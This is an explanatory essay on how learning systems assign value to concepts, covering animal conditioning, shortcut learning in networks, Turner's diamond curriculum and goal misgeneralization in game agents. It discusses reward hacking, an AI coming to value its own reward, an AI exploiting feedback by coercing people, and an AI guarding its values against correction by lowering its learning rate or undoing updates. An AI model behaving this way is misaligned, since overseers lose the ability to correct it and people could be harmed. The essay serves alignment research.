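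Neither experiment had control groups, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. A shock might make rats nervous about any light or noise, and illness might put them off any new taste, even if they hadn't learned which cue came before which outcome. Domjan and Van Miller found in 1981 that both effects are real but brief, with the shock effect gone after five minutes and the illness effect gone after six hours.

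They then ran a better experiment. In a single trial, each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste, and straight afterwards got either a shock or a lithium injection. A day later, each rat got the shock or injection it had missed, so all the rats had experienced both shock and illness before the test. Rats almost completely refused to drink if the light had come before the shock or the taste before the illness. The other two combinations had no detectable effect.

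Adult rats might have learned from a lifetime of meals that food can make them sick and that noises don't. Domjan and Gemberling tested this with one-day-old pups. Pups that young can't see or hear, so the experiment compared taste with the feel of a cardboard floor. The pups learned to avoid the taste after illness and the cardboard after shock, which suggests that the bias is largely innate. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies with all four combinations of cue and outcome, which is a small base for such a famous effect, though the later studies are careful.

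Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea may receive input from the brain's taste area but not from the areas for sight and hearing. The predictor that makes a rat freeze would receive input from the sight and hearing areas but not from the taste area. This fits the results well, but the restriction is probably not complete. Domjan notes that other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock, though under quite different conditions. The freezing predictor may therefore receive some taste input but learn from it slowly, or some other predictor may do the learning.

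### Disconnecting a proxy

Byrnes gives two reasons why restricting a predictor's inputs could be a good idea. A good prior makes learning faster, and more accurate predictions don't necessarily improve the larger system that the predictor is part of.

A designer who wants an AI to value happiness could use the same trick by leaving the concept "smile" in the world model but disconnecting it from the value function. The AI would still recognize smiles and treat them as evidence that someone is happy. If smiles and happiness always occurred together in training, "happiness" would gain the full value of 1 and the predictions would be as accurate as before.

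The restriction makes the value function less accurate when some rewarded smiles are forced. If one rewarded smile in ten is forced, the restricted value function gives that smile no value and so fails to predict one reward in ten. The designer wants this inaccuracy, because those rewards were mistakes. But each mistaken reward still produces a prediction error, which gives credit to any other connected concept that is active. If a camera is present at every forced smile and rarely otherwise, "camera" will gain nearly the full value. The designer then has to disconnect "camera" too, along with any concept that later gains value in the same way.

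*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) reports that a similar restriction hurt a real network's performance. The network had to sort handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The digits were red or green, and in training the color matched the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the batch. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only the digit's shape could score at most 75%. In the test images, the color matched the label only 10% of the time.

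| Input | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Gray digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Removing the color lowered training accuracy by about 18 percentage points and raised test accuracy by about 49. The removal was easy because the researchers knew that color was the proxy and could delete it without changing the shapes. A designer can't as easily remove smiles from an AI's experience while keeping the happiness. Color also predicted the training labels better than shape did, so even an unbiased network would have used it.

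### Features that networks find easy

Most artificial networks receive all their inputs together, but they don't use them equally. They tend to fit their training data with a simple function even when a more complex one would fit just as well, a tendency researchers call *simplicity bias*.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested this bias with cues that predicted the label equally well. In one experiment, each picture showed an object with a certain color, shape, size and orientation. During training, all four always changed together, so a network could use any one of them to choose correctly among three labels. The researchers then showed the networks new combinations, such as the color from one class with the shape from another, to find out which cue each network had learned.

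Three very different kinds of network all learned color, with accuracy near 100% when their answers were scored by color. Two of the three were at chance, 33%, on every other cue. The third also learned a little about size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking of cues was much the same across ten training runs with different random starting weights. Reynolds's two pigeons, by contrast, learned different cues from the same training.

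Scimeca and colleagues measured each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest network that could learn that cue alone with less than 1% training error. Color took about 1,200 adjustable weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even their largest network, with 273,000 weights, couldn't fully learn orientation. The order of complexity matched the order in which the networks used the cues.

Their explanation is that simple functions are far more common among the possible settings of a network's weights. If someone picks the weights at random, the probability of getting a function f is at most about

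p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants. The limit halves each time K(f) grows by 1/a. Training is more likely to end at a kind of solution that takes up more of the space, although it doesn't pick solutions at random. When the researchers started training near a network that used shape, size or orientation, a large enough change to its weights moved it towards using color.

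When the networks could no longer use color, they switched to size, the next simplest cue. Similarly, with photographs of faces, networks relied mostly on ethnicity, and when ethnicity no longer helped, they relied on gender more than age. A designer who rules out one proxy may therefore just shift the network to the next easiest one, and many proxies could be easier to learn than the concept she intended.

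### Predictivity and availability

A network can also favor a feature that is easy to extract over one that is more accurate. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial data with two features and varied these properties independently. In one test, one feature was right 90% of the time, and the other was right 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the stronger signal more than an ideal statistical classifier would, and this bias was greater in networks with more layers. Making one colored object larger than another in pictures had a similar effect.

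They also trained networks to sort celebrity photographs by whether the person was labeled "attractive" and varied how well a smile predicted that label. The networks relied on smiles more than the statistics justified.

Networks without nonlinear units showed little of this bias. The features in Hermann's data sometimes conflicted, and enough conflicting examples will move a linear model towards the right weights, however strong each signal is. In the earlier calculation, the more strongly active concept received more credit even in a linear value function, and no event could correct the split because the two concepts always occurred together.

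Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for a very wide network with one layer of nonlinear units. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the strength of the feature's signal and μ rises with its predictivity. A feature that predicts correctly 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, compared with about 1.04 for one that does so 85% of the time. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's signal is more than about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation relies on several simplifications, so this number is a rough guide.

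Later papers have tried to explain what makes a feature available. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that networks trained on colored digits first learn the feature that varies most across the raw images, which is color. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that, in tasks that depend on texture, networks often used a few low-frequency components, which capture broad changes across an image, although the many high-frequency ones predicted the answer better. Availability may also be hard to separate from predictivity in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose when it predicted the answer better.

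Gradient descent's bias toward simple features depends partly on the network's activation function, the formula that turns each unit's input into its output. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks that shifted from simple features to more complex ones after a change to only this function. With enough training, though, they went back to relying mainly on the simple ones.

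### Gradient starvation and overshadowing

A network may learn an easy feature first and then never get around to the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this *gradient starvation*, after finding that common features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues worked out how it happens in classifiers that learn by *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for choosing among labels. If s is the network's score in favor of the right answer, the loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the push that the example gives to the weights is proportional to

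1 / (1 + eˢ)

The push is 0.5 at a score of 0 and about 0.007, or 75 times weaker, once an easy feature has raised the score to 5. The network then learns almost nothing about the harder feature from that example, even though the example still contains it. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to learning chess from a book that marks every best move with a red arrow, where a network that has learned to follow the arrows no longer makes the errors it would need to learn chess.

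The researchers also tested a remedy, a penalty on large scores that keeps the network from becoming so confident that it stops learning from its examples. They used it on celebrity photographs in which hair color was correlated with gender, and blond men made up less than 1% of the training set. An ordinary network classified hair color correctly in 94.6% of all photographs but only 40.4% of those of blond men. With the penalty, accuracy was 91.6% overall and 83.2% for the group on which the network did worst. The researchers had to tune the penalty separately for blond and dark hair.

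Starvation works much like overshadowing under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, since the feature learned fastest removes most of the shared error. A rat in an overshadowing experiment can already see the light and hear the tone, and only has to learn what they predict. But a network that takes pixels as input has to build its feature detectors from the same error signal, so starvation can also keep it from forming a good detector. Pezeshki and colleagues' proof is for cross-entropy, which only approaches zero, whereas the squared error in the earlier calculations reaches zero when the total value is right. The proof therefore doesn't automatically apply to a value function trained with squared error.

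A network may also learn a feature that doesn't affect its answers. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on pairs of pictures, either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either picture was enough to give the right label, but the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the strongest components of networks trained on the same task and found that the networks generally do learn the vehicle too. This is closer to the view that blocked rats learn about the light but don't use what they learned.

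### How much data it takes to change features

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the choice of feature as a problem of compression. The learner picks the rule with the smallest total cost:

cost = L + N·D

A rule's total length in bits is L + ND, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. Suppose a rule based on color takes 1,000 bits to describe and a rule based on shape takes 5,000, but correcting the color rule's predictions takes half a bit more per image. The color rule then has the shorter total length until there are 8,000 images, after which the shape rule does. In tests on colored digits, neural networks switched features in the order this theory predicts.

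More data helps the learner value the intended feature only if that feature predicts the reward better than the simpler one does. When smiles and happiness always occur together, they predict the reward equally well, so the learner still favors the simpler rule however many examples it sees.

Too much data can also do harm. Marty and colleagues marked each image with a watermark that identified its source. A rule based on memorizing the watermarks predicted the training labels best, but it was complex and could fail on images from new sources. With a moderate amount of data, simplicity bias kept the networks from learning this rule.

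### When the value function reads a world model

Nearly all of these networks started from raw images. In Byrnes's account, the value function instead takes as input concepts that the world model has already learned, which changes which concepts are simple to value. Marty and colleagues note that L depends on what the learner already knows. A network that starts from pixels can detect a smile mostly from the shape of a mouth, but detecting happiness takes a long computation over faces, voices and circumstances. If the world model already has a variable for each, a linear value function needs only one weight for either. The gap between 1,200 weights for color and more than 273,000 for orientation would also disappear if the world model had a variable for each.

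There is some evidence that rats assign value to concepts as well as to sensations. Peter Holland reported in 1981 that after rats had learned that a tone signaled a food, making them ill following the tone gave them an aversion to the food, even though they hadn't just tasted it. Presumably the tone activated their concept of the food, and that concept acquired a negative value. The bias towards taste may still have helped, since the rats linked the illness to a flavor they were expecting.

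This weakens the argument that an AI will value smiles because smiles are simple. It doesn't make "smile" and "happiness" equally easy to value, because "smile" may still be more strongly active or involve more units. "Happiness" may also be spread over several variables, or the world model may divide things up differently.

A world model also makes complex proxies easy to value. "My trainer will approve of this" would be very hard to compute from pixels, so simplicity bias would make a network that starts from pixels less likely to learn it. In a good world model, it could be a single variable, as easy to value as happiness. The protection that Marty and colleagues found against watermarks would then no longer apply.

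Reward models for chatbots give some idea of what happens in practice. A reward model is a network, usually built from a pretrained language model, that learns from human ratings to score answers. It starts with a rich set of concepts but still picks up simple proxies. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and expressions of confidence among the features these models reward in place of quality. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) adds sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). Length is simple in any representation, but sycophancy is a complex proxy that a model could hardly detect without already understanding a good deal about people.

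Which proxy a model learns is also less predictable than Scimeca's experiments suggest. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on multiple-choice math questions where picking option A tended to earn reward. Answer position is a very simple feature, and some models soon chose A most of the time, even on questions without that bias. But how quickly and strongly they did so varied between models and between training runs of the same model.

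## How the order of learning fixes or changes what is valued

Two training runs with the same rewarded events can produce different values if the events come in a different order. Suppose the designer now rewards the earlier learner, which has learning rates of 0.3 for "smile" and 0.1 for "happiness", for every happy person, smiling or not. The learner meets 20 happy people who smile and 20 who don't.

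| Which people come first | Final value of "smile" | Final value of "happiness" |
|---|---|---|
| Those who smile | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Those who don't | 0.09 | 0.91 |

If the learner sees the smiling people first, "smile" gains three quarters of the value before the learner sees anyone who is happy without smiling. Seeing those people later doesn't lower the value of "smile", because a concept's value doesn't change while the concept is inactive. If the learner sees the people who don't smile first, "happiness" has already reached 0.88 by the time a smile appears, so little error remains and "smile" gains little value.

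More training could erase the difference. If both kinds of people kept appearing in a mixture, either learner would end with 0 for "smile" and 1 for "happiness", the only weights that predict every reward. The order has a permanent effect only if training stops before the learner reaches those weights, or if more than one set of weights predicts every reward. Researchers call this dependence on history *path dependence*.

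### Finders Keepers

Byrnes says credit assignment follows a "Finders Keepers" rule, in which the first concept to predict a reward well keeps the credit, even if another concept predicts it equally well. He thinks this is related to blocking, which rats don't show reliably. Early in training, the rule favors crude concepts, since a learner probably has a concept of an upturned mouth long before it has one of happiness.

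A concept learned later can still take over from an earlier one if it predicts the reward better. Suppose "happiness" enters the world model only after "smile" has reached the full value of 1, and the designer withholds the reward on forced smiles. About four forced smiles, with enough happy ones in between, bring "smile" down to 0.75, the value it would have had if both concepts had been present from the start. The head start therefore makes little difference in this case, but it is permanent if there are no forced smiles.

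Some learned reactions also prevent their own correction. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of fear of spiders, which the blogger Scott Alexander had discussed under the name "trapped priors". Merely thinking of a spider makes a frightened person's heart race, and that reaction matches the prediction that caused it, so there is no error to learn from. Seeing thousands of harmless garden spiders may not reduce the fear, and the person may need carefully designed exposure therapy.

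### Turner's diamond curriculum

If early credit goes to whatever concepts the world model already has, a designer can try to teach it the intended concept before the first reward. The world model can learn without rewards, so she can train it first for as long as she likes. She can then start giving rewards in situations where the intended concept stands out.

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner worked out a curriculum of this kind for training an AI to make a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the question of what people value, and in his story it doesn't matter that the AI kills everyone. He made up the details to show that such a plan could work, and had no experimental results.

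A large network first learns to predict many kinds of data and to imitate people acting in simulations. The data contain more diamonds than usual, and some of the people walk up to diamonds because they want them. After this training, the network should have a concept of a diamond. The trainers then put the network in control of a robot, reward it for approaching a diamond, and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. With tools that show which features are active inside the network, the trainers could adjust the scenes until only the diamond concept separates the right approaches from the wrong ones.

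Turner also relays Charles Foster's suggestion to put a label reading "diamond" beneath each diamond. This should activate the diamond concept more strongly, so that it gets more of the credit. But the label would be a proxy until the trainers removed it or penalized the AI for approaching labels without diamonds.

The tasks then get harder. The AI starts by walking to a diamond and later has to win simulated chess games and solve real mazes, and each task ends with a diamond and a reward. The trainers also have it choose between two guaranteed diamonds and a 50% chance of five. They penalize the first choice and reward the second, which teaches the AI to prefer more diamonds on average. The world model keeps learning throughout and may form advanced concepts that people don't share. Turner expects the AI to keep valuing "diamond" because acting on that concept already earns the reward. This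 "gradient starves" the alternatives, meaning that little gradient is left to strengthen them.

He expects the AI to value reward only weakly, because it won't understand its own training until it already values diamonds. Once the AI can reflect on its values, it sees that changing them would lead to fewer diamonds, so it protects them.

Turner's argument from gradient starvation is less secure than it looks. His AI learns by a *policy-gradient* method, which makes rewarded actions more probable. In the usual version, if the AI takes an action that had probability p and gets a reward R, the push on that action's score is proportional to

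R(1 − p)

At a probability of 0.99, the update is a fiftieth as large as at 0.5, so other concepts gain little from tasks the AI has mastered. But the curriculum keeps adding tasks it hasn't mastered, and these bring back large updates that can strengthen any active concept.

Some critics also objected that an AI trained only to approach diamonds never learns to think, while harder tasks teach it to value other things, such as understanding the world. Turner agrees that other values would form. The AI in his story ends up wanting power and victories in games as well as diamonds, and his plan only requires the desire for diamonds to be the strongest.

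One early commenter doubted that order matters much in very large networks. Each update changes such a network only slightly, so it stays close to a linear model, and the commenter expected this to weaken path dependence. The commenter added that larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore it. Linearity alone can't remove the effect, because the learner in the example of the 40 happy people was linear. But order stopped mattering in that example once both kinds of people kept appearing, and Turner gives little reason to think that the effects of early training on diamonds would last through long and varied training.

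Turner cites research that found that networks with different architectures learn the examples in a dataset in a similar order, as evidence that early training is predictable. The pattern held on common image benchmarks and one text benchmark, but not on some artificial datasets. If it holds more widely, researchers could use small networks to predict which concepts a larger one is likely to value first, although this would not establish whether those values last.

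Timing is a further difficulty. Turner calls each learned influence on the AI's decisions a "shard", and *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) applies his approach to human values. If the training tasks are too simple, the AI learns habits that don't need to refer to people at all, and if they are too hard, it may settle for habits that are merely better than nothing. For example, a beginner who plays only against the chess program Stockfish and gets a reward for each captured piece will learn to trade pieces and never learn to win. An AI that starts protecting its values too early will preserve crude ones, and one that starts too late will already have found the errors in its reward function.

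Turner replied that he saw no reason to assume a narrow safe zone between two bad ones. He thought values might form so robustly that the obvious setups would work, though he didn't claim to know this. He and his critic both wanted researchers to test how different curricula generalize in video games and simulated robots, which would be a better guide than either argument.

Turner concedes that using diamonds instead of human values made his task easier. A trainer can replace a diamond with a sapphire, but it is much harder to present an unhappy person who is otherwise identical to a happy one.

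### Reward as a thing to value

A concept learned late can also gain value because of the reward function's mistakes. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* points out that a value function that assigns value to reward itself is trivially consistent with any history of rewards, including mistaken ones.

Suppose "happiness" already has the full value of 1 when the AI forms the concept "I am being rewarded", which is active whenever the reward fires. The AI already predicts its rewards perfectly, so the new concept gains no value. Then the detector starts to make occasional mistakes, either missing a happy person or firing when nobody is happy. If both concepts have a learning rate of 0.1, each mistake moves 5% of the remaining value of "happiness" to the new concept, as long as enough correct rewards follow for their combined value to return to 1. After 14 mistakes,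 more than half the value has moved. Eventually all of it does, because only the new concept predicts the reward correctly every time.

This calculation assumes that the AI notices the reward soon enough for the concept to be active during the update. It also shows how much Turner's prediction depends on accurate rewards. He allows for occasional mistakes by the trainer, but even rare mistakes could add up if the AI keeps learning for years.

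Training the world model first weakens Turner's argument. The richer the model is before the first reward, the more likely it is to include the concept of reward, and a model trained on web text would already contain information about reinforcement learning. Turner would reply that having a concept of reward in general is different from detecting one's own reward.

Judging by humans, the drift toward wanting reward can stop well before that desire replaces all others. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has some desire to feel good, which is roughly the human version of wanting reward, but that nearly everyone also cares about other things.

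### Too much updating or too little

A designer worried about this drift could stop updating the value function while the world model keeps learning. Byrnes thinks an AI could remain very capable with those updates stopped or restricted, because it could still learn facts and make plans, though it might lose some ability to form useful habits.

It is hard to know when to stop updating the values. With too much updating, they fit the reward function so closely that the AI exploits the function's errors. For instance, if human feedback counts as reward, the AI might kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback. But the values keep whatever mistakes they had if there is too little updating. Byrnes therefore describes specification gaming as the result of updates that made the values worse, and goal misgeneralization as the result of updates that never took place.

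Ordinary machine learning has a similar-looking problem called overfitting, in which a model learns the real pattern in its data first and the noise later. Engineers often deal with it by stopping training early. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested in 2020 that an AI might likewise learn a fairly simple model of human values first, and the complicated details of how people collected its data only later. Some form of noise in training could then keep it at the simpler stage.

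Byrnes is skeptical, because the intended concept may not be the simpler one. Avoiding getting caught in a lie requires a model of what other people believe, just as honesty does. He is fairly sure that an AI would learn the proxy (not getting caught) first, since getting caught is tied directly to something the AI can observe, the other person's annoyance. The AI's values would then be wrong from the first update, so there would be no good time to stop training. An AI can also learn to exploit some errors in its reward function while its other values remain undertrained.

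Byrnes sees more promise in blocking only certain updates. In a plan he published in 2023, the designers find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AI and set its value very high by hand. Other desires can keep changing, but the code prevents this one from weakening and any other from becoming as strong. If the designers have found the right concept, this avoids the question of which concept gets credit for the reward. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about the plan.

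Human compassion may rely on a different restriction on learning. Byrnes says he would refuse to vaporize a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would ever know. He proposes that the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings only when innate detectors sense a real person nearby, such as by a face or voice. When nobody is there, the learning rate is zero, but the learned predictor can still respond to the thought of someone suffering. People can therefore get away with harming an absent friend without gradually unlearning their concern.

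A reader objected that people lived alongside slaves for most of history and felt little compassion for them. The reader thought much of morality comes from culture, which first changes the world model and only later changes what people feel. Byrnes's mechanism could explain how concern survives once someone has it, but it doesn't explain why people so often felt none when they were around someone suffering.

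### An AI that guards its own values

The AI may decide which updates to allow. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AI could likewise avoid any situation whose rewards would change its desires. It would only need to understand enough to predict what the experience would do to it, even without access to its own code. If it had that access, it could lower its own learning rate, or install a button that lets it inspect each update and undo it.

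Byrnes expects most AIs with goals about the distant future to want to keep those goals. He compares them to a man who has spent years leading a nuclear disarmament campaign and is offered a meditation workshop that would leave him perfectly content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he would stop working on disarmament. But Byrnes doesn't think AIs will inevitably resist changes to their values, because people often welcome such changes as they age and believe they have become wiser.

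An AI can also have desires about its own desires. It might value obeying the law but dislike having that value, which would give it a reason to change itself, either by editing its code or by choosing what to think about while credit assignment runs. Byrnes thinks the two kinds of desire are more likely to agree by default, because an AI that wants to obey the law can work out that continuing to want this will keep it obeying.

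Whether it is good that an AI protects its own values depends on what those values are when it starts protecting them. Turner's plan relies on this self-protection to preserve the desire for diamonds, but it would preserve a desire for shiny stones equally well. Early in training, a brain-like AI has the wrong values but is too incompetent to defend them. By the time it is competent enough, the designers need it to endorse further correction. Byrnes calls this change a "terrifying handoff". He doesn't think designers can avoid it by making a very intelligent AI unable to interfere with correction.

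Self-protection also makes the outcome harder to predict. A designer can study the reward function to guess what an AI that fits it perfectly would do. But if the AI freezes its values partway through training, those values depend on what it learned first, and perhaps on the random numbers used to start it.

### When the world model changes

A value's effect can change even if the value itself is not updated, because the concept it is attached to can change. Byrnes calls a deep change of this kind an *ontological crisis*. For example, a religious person who wants to get into heaven may lose their faith and find that the goal no longer refers to anything.

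In his AI example, the goal is "do what I, the human, want you to do". At first the AI has a crude idea of human psychology and pictures its supervisor as a single rational agent, so the goal seems clear. Later it learns that the supervisor has contradictory wishes that vary with the situation. The AI still values the same goal, but it is no longer obvious what would satisfy it. Such a change could come even after seven years of faithful service. For example, the AI might read a philosophy book, come to believe that everything is conscious, and so value people no more than rocks.

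Turner lists a version of this among his open questions. The AI he describes might believe that it is a robot and value being near diamonds, then discover that it is a program running across a server farm. It isn't clear what being near a diamond would then mean to it.

An AI can also meet a case that the concept it values never had to cover. Helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith fits some parts of "human flourishing" and conflicts with others. Byrnes thinks a person would keep thinking about the case and consult their innate social reactions until they had a view. An AI whose value function no longer updates has no such reactions unless its designers have built them in. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused old concept with new ones. These would start at neutral and leave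 the AI indifferent, except where they overlapped with the old concept and inherited some of its value.

Byrnes warns that people often underestimate this problem when they test a phrase like "human flourishing" on strange cases. Because the phrase partly means "good", they consult their own values, and the concept seems to extend perfectly well. The reader who raised slavery thought an AI might do something similar, since models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had anticipated a related argument. He thinks even bizarre science-fiction scenarios are familiar to a language model, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them.

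A sharper concept would be less likely to break. But Byrnes knows of none that would stay sharp in any future the AI might create, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other dangerous AIs. "Diamond" is fairly sharp, but the AI that values diamonds in Turner's story kills everyone. Some researchers expect a poorly extended concept to produce a future that is merely worse than it could have been. Byrnes expects more blatant failures, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

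## Training environments that separate the intended goal from its proxies

A designer can't easily change a learner's built-in biases, but she can choose the situations in which it learns. In the smile calculation, "smile" and "happiness" shared the value while they always occurred together, and adding forced smiles that earned no reward shifted the value to "happiness". Researchers have tried the same approach with neural networks learning to play simple video games.

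### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a collection of games that generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't do well by memorizing a few. Each agent was a network that saw only the screen pixels. One part, the *policy*, chose actions, and another, the value function, predicted reward. Training typically lasted 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The researchers then changed one feature of the levels and tested the agents without further training.

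| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right end, next to a wall | Coin in any reachable place | Ran to the right end and usually ignored the coin |
| Maze, first version | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow diagonal line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
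| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The reward functions were correct throughout. In CoinRun, for example, only the coin gave reward. The agent kept its skills in the test levels, where it still dodged enemies and got past obstacles while heading to the wrong place. The second maze differs slightly because neither object fully matches the yellow line. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape, and it fits the preference for color that other networks have shown.

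In Keys and Chests, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, only half of the keys were useful, and picking up the others delayed the reward, but the agent collected them anyway. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

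The CoinRun agent often got the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their trained agent with one that effectively couldn't see the coin. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so it may have had a weak tendency to go for it.

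Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that must hold before an agent can competently pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal. First, the training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels, rather than memorize sequences of moves that fail there. Second, a proxy must coincide with the intended goal in training but not in the test. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the learner's biases favor the proxy. The researchers expect these biases to favor proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that occur more often.

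They also propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or is just lost. The test compares how probable the agent's path is under a model of a goal-directed agent heading for a particular place and under a model of a simple device that reacts to whatever is in front of it. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it gets little reward and its path fits the first model better. On a small grid, a path to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for a lost policy's path. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex environments.

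### What the value function had learned

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's value function separately from its policy. They gave the value function 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference. The value function seemed to respond to the end of the level, most likely to the wall there.

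They then made the end wall permeable. The value function gave its highest scores when the agent was touching the wall but had not yet gone through. The agent went straight through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, whereas a policy pursuing the wall would have made it stop there or come back. The value function and the policy had learned different proxies, the wall and moving right respectively.

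This can happen because this kind of agent uses its value function only during training, to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than predicted. The policy chooses the actions, and after training it acts without the value function. Even a value function with the right goal therefore wouldn't guarantee that an agent like the one in CoinRun has a policy with the same goal. In Byrnes's account, a thought's valence determines whether the thought persists, so a brain-like AI couldn't act independently of its value function so easily.

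Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, credit for the reward couldn't have gone to the coin instead of the wall, because the agent had no concept of a coin. The network learned its features from reward, and because the coin always sat beside the wall, telling the two apart wouldn't have earned more reward. Byrnes's learner also builds a world model by predicting what it will see, so it would probably have learned to represent the coin. CoinRun is therefore better evidence about networks that start from pixels than about learners that already have the intended concept.

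### Two goals in one maze-solving network

A maze-solving network learned to represent its intended goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network from Langosco's project that had trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5-by-5 area in the upper right corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, so the network had to choose between them.

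The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. Walking distance to the cheese mattered, and straight-line distance mattered even among mazes with the same walking distance. Seeing the cheese nearby on the screen seemed to make the agent pursue it.

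The network therefore had at least two goals, and the situation influenced which one it pursued. Alex Turner, one of the project's researchers, had predicted in 2022 that agents would acquire many motives tied to particular situations. This result is a small example of that, although the three distances failed to predict nearly a fifth of the network's choices.

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 channels, the strong activations marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

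Setting one of the network's 32,768 activations at that stage to a large positive number often made it go towards the corresponding spot and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must have tracked the cheese too.

The network thus represented the intended concept, which affected its decisions even when the network went to the corner. Training may explain the difference from CoinRun. The cheese moved around within its small area during training, so the network had to find it, whereas the coin was always at the wall.

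### Moving the coin

The obvious remedy is to put the coin somewhere else in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a larger share of levels than the last. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) was enough to make the agents miss it much less often, and larger shares helped more.

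*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another version, in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level. Agents trained this way later collected coins anywhere in a level, including places where they had never seen one. So the training cases that separate the intended goal from its proxies don't have to resemble every case the agent will meet later.

The maze required more variation. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in increasingly large areas around the upper right corner. As the area grew, the agents did better in fully random mazes, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the area was quite large, even after going there had stopped being a reliable way to find the cheese. Going to the corner still brought them close to the cheese, which may explain why the habit lasted.

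These fixes were easy because the researchers knew what the proxy was. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tested whether a language model could find the proxy. They paused a maze agent's training two thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 a description of the task and 300 examples of the agent's behavior. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese was always in the same location. It also listed other possible flaws, which Nait El Barj and Sautory didn't pursue.

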